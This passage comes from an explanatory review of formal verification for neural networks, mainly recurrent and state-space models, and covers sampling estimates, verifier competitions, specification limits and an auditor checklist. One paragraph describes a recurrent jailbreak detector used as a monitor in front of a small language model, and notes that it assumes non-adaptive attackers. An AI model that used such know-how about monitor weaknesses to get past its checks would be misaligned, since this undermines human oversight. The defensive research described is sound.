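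This is the mode-by-mode description from hybrid systems, and exact tools could make part of it rigorous. With only two nonzero inputs in fixed positions, the input space is a plane, and its linear regions are wedges, as in the 10-parameter network. A verifier could probably confirm the 100% figure by checking the 45 pairs of positions one at a time. But the analysis cannot explain the 4.7% error rate, because the errors disappear when the other inputs are zero. A commenter in the thread asked Keane to turn the argument into an estimate of accuracy, noting that this would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

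Another reader of ARC's post studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. A combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest arrived, explains about 99% of the variation in what these neurons receive from the memory. The reader called this far from a complete explanation and had not looked at ten of the other neurons.

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) estimates the average output of feedforward networks with random weights. For wide networks, the estimates are more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. ARC compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, extending it to trained networks, to be much harder.

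### How often does an agent choose a bad action?

The memories that an agent with a recurrent network can hold in a given situation depend on what it has seen and done before, so there is no simple input distribution like ARC's. Marzari and Marchesini estimate what share of these memories lead to a bad action.

They prove that calculating this share exactly is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems that count solutions instead of asking whether one exists, such as counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a 3-SAT formula. The proof needs only one time step. With the observation fixed, the policy is a function of its memory, so we can treat the memory as the input of a feedforward network. Earlier work showed how to build such a network from a formula so that the volume of inputs with a given property gives the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. An algorithm that could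 always compute the volume quickly would therefore also count the assignments quickly, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

An approximate answer can be much easier. If we can draw random memories from the right set, the number of samples needed for an error of a few percentage points does not depend on $d$ or $T$. The difficulty is to find the right set, since most combinations of memory values never occur in a real run. The method, RNN-ProVe, works as follows:

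1. While the agent trains, record each situation it encounters together with its memory at that moment.
2. Train a classifier to predict whether a given memory is possible in a given situation.
3. For the situation of interest, draw random memories and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the agent's policy on each of these and count the bad actions.

The guarantee combines the classifier's measured error rate $\hat e$ with two margins for chance, one for measuring that error rate and one for counting the bad actions. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, a margin of $\epsilon$ with a failure probability of at most $\delta$ requires

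$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

samples. In an example from the paper, the classifier is wrong 1% of the time and each margin is 2 percentage points, so the total error is at most 5 points. For 99.9% confidence, each of the two measurements takes about 10,400 samples.

Marzari and Marchesini tested agents that cross a grid with obstacles and pairs of agents that push a box together. The agents use GRU memories, not ReLU ones. As a baseline, they adapted the linear bounds of Ko and colleagues to calculate the share without sampling, with a limit of 45 minutes. The following results use a million random memories, before filtering:

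| Task | $d$ | Baseline | RNN-ProVe | Without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.43% (216 s) | 1.42% ± 1.0 | 23.9% |
| 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.0% (1,051 s) | 13.4% ± 1.05 | 21.2% |
| 16 × 16 grid | 12 | timeout | 0.79% ± 2.61 | 4.9% |
| Box, 10 × 10 | 16 | not applicable | 1.18% ± 1.76 | not reported |
| Box, 20 × 20 | 32 | not applicable | 1.73% ± 2.12 | not reported |

Each RNN-ProVe estimate took less than 0.05 seconds, evidently not counting the time to collect the data and train the classifier. Without the classifier, the estimate for the smallest grid is about 17 times too high.

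On the two smaller grids, the estimates agree well with the baseline. In the other three rows, the margin is larger than the estimate, so the results are consistent with no violations. For the 16 × 16 grid, the result is also consistent with a rate of 3.4%. More samples would reduce that grid's margin only slightly, since the classifier's error rate accounts for 1.64 of the 2.61 percentage points.

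The guarantee also does not apply directly to the value that the method reports. The theorem defines the true value as a share of all conceivable memories, while the method reports a share of the memories that the classifier accepts. On the smallest grid, the classifier accepts about 13% of the random memories, so the two shares can differ by a factor of about eight. The classifier's error rate also comes from held-out examples in its own dataset, and it may be higher on the random memories that the method draws later.

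Even a perfect estimate would not show how often the agent fails in use, because the method weights all possible memories equally. If 13% of the possible memories lead toward a collision but the agent rarely holds any of them, it will rarely collide.

Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations require very large samples. If the true violation rate is 1 in 13,000, as for ARC's smallest network, estimating it to within half its value with 95% confidence requires about 1.2 billion samples by Hoeffding's inequality. A calculation that takes the low rate into account requires only about 200,000, but that is still far more work than measuring the angles of two wedges.

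## What does this imply for auditing larger sequential models?

Exact methods have certified ReLU recurrent networks with up to 64 hidden neurons, and approximate methods have reached 128. A language model has billions of parameters and a different architecture. To apply these methods to one, an auditor would have to deal with the new architecture, the lack of a formula for good behavior, possible errors in the verifier, and the model's size, which is not the worst of these problems.

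### Gates, products and softmax

Every exact method so far relies on one fact: once the activation pattern is fixed, each step is affine. This fails for an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a second memory, the cell state $c_t$, next to its hidden state:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ have entries between 0 and 1 and control how much the network forgets, takes in and outputs. The network computes each gate by applying a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the current input and the last hidden state, and computes the new content $g_t$ the same way, but with tanh. Replacing the sigmoid and tanh curves with short straight segments would not remove the products. Both factors of $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ depend on the earlier inputs, and the product of two affine functions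 is quadratic. A verifier therefore has no finite list of affine modes to check and has to enclose the products in something simpler.

*Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023) extended star sets to two LSTM classifiers and one that combines an LSTM with convolutional layers. Progress since then has been modest. The sparse star sets of Choi and colleagues handled LSTM and GRU networks for two steps, and DeepPrism's tests on digit images used networks with 32 units and four or seven steps.

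Interval arithmetic can fail completely on such networks. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, construct an LSTM with two hidden units in which input disturbances of size $\varepsilon$ move the memory only by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Interval arithmetic still gives a box at least 0.94 wide, however small $\varepsilon$ is, when the hidden values can only range from −1 to 1. In the gated networks they trained, the boxes stopped being informative after a few dozen tokens.

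State-space models such as Mamba are much easier to analyze over time. Each number in their memory follows its own rule,

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad 0 \le a_t < 1,$$

and the network computes $a_t$ and $u_t$ from recent inputs, never from the memory. A verifier can therefore find the ranges of $a_t$ and $u_t$ first and use them to update the range of $h_t$. Xie and Alanwar prove that, given those ranges, interval arithmetic finds the exact range of $h_t$ at every step. The recurrence adds no error of its own. The remaining error comes from computing the ranges of $a_t$ and $u_t$, and it can be large.

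These models also have simple invariants. If $a_t$ never exceeds $\bar a < 1$ and $u_t$ lies between $-\bar u$ and $\bar u$, a memory that starts at zero always stays within

$$\frac{\bar u}{1 - \bar a}$$

of zero. For $\bar a = 0.5$ and $\bar u = 1$ the limit is 2, as it was for the ReLU neuron that halves its memory. Xie and Alanwar develop this idea into certificates for stacks of such layers, at a cost that does not depend on the length of the text. A certificate can cover a document preceded by any number of copies of a chosen passage, with a different disturbance in each copy. It can also cover every possible text made from a given set of tokens, but in their tests this was informative mainly when the set contained a single token. A guarantee against arbitrary preceding text is still missing.

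Some state-space models use complex numbers, which rotate the memory, and then boxes can fail again. In one example, a memory of two numbers follows

$$h_t = 0.6\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} h_{t-1} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} x_t.$$

Each step rotates the old memory by 45 degrees and shortens it by about 15%. But an upright square must be larger to contain a rotated one, so the box grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. If the inputs stay between −0.01 and 0.01, the true memory never gets further than 0.047 from zero, but after 20 steps the box extends to 0.93 in each direction. Xie and Alanwar show that a disk, which looks the same after rotation, stays within 0.047.

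A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has no recurrent memory of this kind. It compares each position in the text with other positions by multiplying numbers computed from both. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, which the network uses to average information from those positions. This computation has products in two places, with exponentials in between. A language model of this type also keeps data about every earlier token, so its state grows with the text. The usual kind of invariant, a set within a fixed space of memories, therefore does not carry over directly.

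Much of the work on transformers is about enclosing the products. Suppose $q$ and $k$ both lie between −1 and 1. The planes $1 + q - k$ and $1 - q + k$ are both above the product $qk$ everywhere, but either can be far off. At $q = 1$, $k = -1$ the product is −1, the first plane gives 3, and the second gives exactly −1. The smaller of the two would be a better bound, but it is bent, and a verifier that propagates linear bounds needs a flat one. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, express the bent bound with a ReLU, which is possible because

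$$\min(A, B) = A - \mathrm{ReLU}(A - B).$$

They can then apply existing ReLU relaxations and adjust the slope to suit the property. They tested the method on ten text sentiment classifiers, including the small language model TinyBERT, with 140 robustness questions for each. It was more precise than the previous best method on most questions but took somewhat longer. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

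*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes up to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and checks whether the model's choice among 50,257 possible next tokens stays the same under small changes to the input. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor, and the paper compares the resulting verdicts with random sampling and attacks. A factor of 2 removed the false certificates that these tests had exposed, and none turned up in 450 checks on GPT-2 and the smaller BERT-tiny. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 also reduced the share of certified cases at a disturbance of 0.002 from 54% to 40%. The test results are useful evidence, but they do not make the method sound, so the word "certified" in the title is too strong.

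### What feedforward verifiers now handle

The annual neural-network verification competition is the best measure of what current tools can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in that track, either with a proof or with a counterexample. It propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits neurons where the bounds are too loose. These are some of its results:

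| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small flight controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photo classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

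The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool answered every question about VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of those about transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the proposers of the transformer and TinyImageNet benchmarks left out questions that basic linear bounds could already answer. Some of the VGGNet16 questions also allow only a single pixel to change, so probably few ReLUs are unstable. More unstable ReLUs make a property harder to prove, and the Relusplitter benchmark relies on this by rewriting a network into an equivalent one with more of them.

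Worst-case hardness also doesn't always show up in practice. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, much like the construction used to prove that verification is NP-complete. Four tools solved all 100 instances.

None of the benchmarks that the competition report describes uses a recurrent network. The report gives no description or network type for four of the 30 benchmarks, including one about adaptive cruise control, so those could include a recurrent network. Among the rest, the closest to a sequence task is a benchmark of convolutional networks that read a window of sensor data and predict how long an aircraft part will last. The teams behind α,β-CROWN and PyRAT state that their tools support recurrent networks, and *NNV3* (2026) lists recurrent networks among the architectures that the latest version of NNV can analyze, so a lack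 of software doesn't explain the omission.

Two of the benchmarks contain what a proof for unlimited time needs. An inductive invariant requires checking only one step, and one step of a controlled system is a feedforward network. The flight-controller benchmark in the table combines a controller with a ReLU model of a simple drone and concerns a quantity that should fall as the drone settles. The other, cersyve, has nine control tasks with two to six state variables and tests whether the system never leaves a learned safe region. Three tools settled all 12 of its questions, proving six and refuting six. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate competition category for neural networks inside a control loop, where the tools must follow the whole system over time.

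An auditor with a small recurrent network could therefore apply these much stronger feedforward tools either to the network unrolled for a fixed $T$ or to a single step with a candidate invariant. No one appears to have published results for the competition's leading tools on ReLU recurrent networks, and testing them would take few resources.

### Writing down what the model should do

A controller acts on quantities that engineers already measure and limit. For example, the requirement "the cart must be within 10 of the start" is a pair of linear inequalities. The states that violate it form polyhedra, so the tools can check it directly.

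Nobody can write such inequalities for honesty. A language model outputs a score for each possible next token, and whether the resulting text is honest depends on what the words mean, whether they are true, and perhaps on what the model internally represents as true. Harmlessness is no easier to specify, because the same instructions can be harmless for one reader and dangerous for another. Bollig raises the same problem about pictures of dogs, but it is worse here because people usually agree on which pictures show a dog.

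Some useful properties lie between these extremes. Bollig's example is fairness, which requires that a network deciding on loans not take sensitive features into account. One can state this by requiring two copies of the network to make the same decision on applicants who differ only in such a feature. The competition's older format for writing properties could not refer to several runs of a network, but version 2.0, released in 2026, can. Timing requirements, such as "whenever this variable reaches a critical level, it soon falls below it again", can also be stated exactly. Better formats let tools check more properties, but they don't supply formulas for properties described only in ordinary words.

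The sentence-filter benchmark, safeNLP, shows what happens when people try. One of its networks should recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The proposers, Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and two colleagues, proceed as follows:

1. Take a sentence that asks this question and generate variants with the same meaning, by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase it.
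2. Convert each variant into 30 numbers with a separate, larger network.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all these points.
4. Prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

The fourth step is now routine, and the two best tools settled all 1,080 cases. The property held for 418 boxes and failed for the other 662. It is less clear what either result means for real users. A user may phrase a question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence at all. The proof also covers neither the larger network that produces the 30 numbers nor the chatbot's reply, which is what the user cares about.

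Robustness is a weak substitute for honesty, because a language model that gives the same false answer to every rewording of a question is perfectly robust.

### Trusting the certificate

Even with a good specification, a certificate is only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one, yet eight of the 13 tools incurred penalties. NeuralSAT had 94, including 86 on the sentence filters. Agate had 955, many of which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples, so some penalties were for invalid or missing counterexamples rather than false proofs.

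False proofs are harder to detect. If two tools disagree, the judges require a valid counterexample from the one that reports a violation. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false certificate earns full points. This makes the tool ACT's result on the vision transformers difficult to interpret. ACT certified all 200 cases, while the overall winner certified 123. ACT may simply have better bounds for these networks. However, it received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and the vision transformer benchmark's proposers warn that their benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools because they removed cases with known counterexamples.

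SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, is designed to catch such errors using counterexamples hidden where the usual attacks are unlikely to find them. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it, and α,β-CROWN itself received one.

Rounding causes a different kind of error. Most proofs treat a network's weights and activations as exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates apply to the network in real arithmetic and not to a deployed 32-bit version, although they recheck most of them with rounding in the safe direction. The competition had a related problem because it used to accept counterexamples that slightly violated the conditions, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the input had to satisfy its conditions exactly. A tool still received full points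 if the output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, but this no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof. The organizers add that their check also uses rounded arithmetic, so a borderline case might get a different result on another computer.

In a recurrent network, a rounding error at one step feeds into the next. An auditor can treat each error as an extra disturbance, whose effect fades if the network's memory fades and otherwise accumulates. A certificate for a long run should therefore include a margin that covers the accumulated error.

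The best protection against bugs is a certificate that a much simpler program can check. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) argues this for tools that analyze systems with random events. The tool attaches a few numbers to each state, and a checker confirms that the numbers are consistent from one step to the next. The checker is simple enough to be verified itself, and competitions for software verification and logic solvers already use verified checkers.

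An inductive invariant for a recurrent network has the same form. The set can be found by any method and given to the auditor, who then needs to check only one step. For $d = 16$ and a box-shaped set with 32 faces, the auditor could solve a linear program for each face in each of the 65,536 modes. Solving these roughly two million small programs is slow but feasible, and requires no clever search. For a fixed number of steps, Marabou can produce proofs that serve the same purpose, but they may be very large. The competition's organizers have a longer-term goal of proofs of this kind for every certified property.

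### The case that guarantees can scale

The most persuasive argument is that nobody needs to verify the whole model. In an earlier example, a state $s$ has to stay between −10 and 10, and an action $a$ changes it to $0.5s + a$. A simple filter between the model and the system can pass an action on if the next state would be within the limits and otherwise substitute $a = 0$, which is always safe because $0.5s$ is between −5 and 5. The state then stays within its limits forever. The proof takes one line and doesn't use the model's weights, so the result holds for any model, however large.

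Casadio and colleagues suggest a similar role for their sentence classifiers, as filters on the input to a larger language system. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) attempts this with a recurrent detector that reads the token embeddings of Mamba-130M, a small language model, and flags prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. The design limits the recurrent weights so that each step shrinks the uncertainty about the memory before the next input adds to it, which keeps the total uncertainty bounded for prompts of any length. The detector caught every attack from six families, assuming that attackers do not adapt to it. But the formal result covers only a toy linear version, and a plain linear classifier separates harmful from harmless prompts just as well.

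A second argument is that developers can train networks to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed six image classifiers trained this way to the competition. The smaller of two networks for the CIFAR-10 dataset classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and for 66.0% a verifier can also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per color value alters the answer. For another network of the same design, verified against changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. This training can therefore produce networks with provable guarantees, but guarantees against larger changes come with much lower accuracy.

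Xie and Alanwar trained small sequence models with their length-independent certificate as part of the training objective. Models based on minGRU, a simplified gated network whose gates ignore the memory, kept almost all their certificates however many times the preceding passage was repeated, with over 80% accuracy in every training run. Mamba models did worse, falling below 78% accuracy in two of three runs. However, the minGRU models retain no detectable trace of the document after 4,096 further tokens. A network that forgets quickly is easy to certify because old disturbances fade, but a long memory is often the reason for using a sequential model.

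Understanding a network's mechanism can also shorten a proof. The proof for the two-neuron network took a few lines of algebra once someone noticed that $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, while the mixed-integer solver had to branch. If interpretability researchers found such structure in larger models, a verifier could prove facts about the structure instead of searching through regions.

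Finally, AI systems can do much of the work of building verifiers and finding proofs. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University used the coding tool Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the competition, in two months. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner, and had no penalties. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to proving theorems about seL4, an operating-system kernel. Proofs are unusually safe to delegate because a checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. An AI system could propose thousands of candidate invariants for a recurrent network, and only one would need to pass the checker.

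### The case that they cannot

None of these arguments solves the specification problem. The filter for the state $s$ works because the limits and the system's dynamics are known. A filter for harmful text would need a definition of harm, and a trained classifier only replaces that definition with another network that may be wrong. A powerful proof-writing system may increase the risk, since it can prove a badly chosen property as easily as a good one, and the proof will look just as authoritative.

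Many dangerous actions can be described exactly. Ordinary software can restrict which files an agent can access, how much it can spend, and which commands it can send to a machine. This suggests that auditors should look for guarantees about the actions a model can take before guarantees about what its outputs mean. However, guarantees about actions don't cover harms that consist of text alone, such as deception or dangerous advice.

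ARC argues that interpretability researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Its own 432-parameter network is still not fully understood, so if proofs about large models depend on full understanding, they are a long way off.

Certification does not require full understanding. Lin and Hong certified robustness around individual inputs for networks with $d = 128$, which have over 16,000 recurrent weights, without explaining how the networks work. ARC's standard, an estimate of accuracy over all inputs, is far more demanding than a guarantee near one input. However, guarantees near individual inputs are also far less informative about how a model will behave in use.

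Kaulen objects that better training has little practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees in a reasonable computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions about his six networks. The wider CIFAR-10 network is more accurate than the smaller one, at 85.4%, but has fewer certificates, at 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the wider network's images and 6.6% of the smaller one's, so the true share of robust images could be as high as 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the smaller one. An audit that compared only certificates would favor the smaller network, even though the wider one may well be more robust.

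More computing power and better tools will reduce this problem, and progress in the competition gives some reason for optimism. But they cannot remove it if some safe networks have no short certificate, as most complexity theorists expect.

On balance, the evidence supports formal guarantees for small components with a clearly defined task, including recurrent ones, and for limits on what a larger model can do. It gives little reason to expect a proof soon that a language model is honest. The main obstacle is specifying what to prove, which would remain even if a verifier could handle networks of any size.

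### What to ask for today

For a small recurrent component, such as a controller or a filter in front of a larger model, an auditor can already ask for a definite answer on five points:

1. What exactly is the property? It should be a list of inequalities on the outputs or on the state of the controlled system, and someone who knows the application should confirm that they capture the real requirement.
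2. Which inputs does the result cover? The answer should give the range of every input at every step and the possible starting memories. If the component runs in a loop, it should also state which model of the surroundings the proof uses and how large that model's error can be.
3. For how many steps does it hold? For a component that runs indefinitely, the auditor should ask for an invariant and check it independently.
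4. Which method and tool produced the result, and in what arithmetic? The auditor should also ask whether the tool allowed for rounding and whether it can output a proof for another program to check.
5. Was the verdict exact? A proof from a sound approximate method is enough, but an "unknown" verdict needs a follow-up. Some tools, including NNV3, also have a mode that gives only a probability, and an auditor should not accept such a result as a proof. If the verdict is a violation, the auditor should ask for the input sequence and run it on the deployed network.
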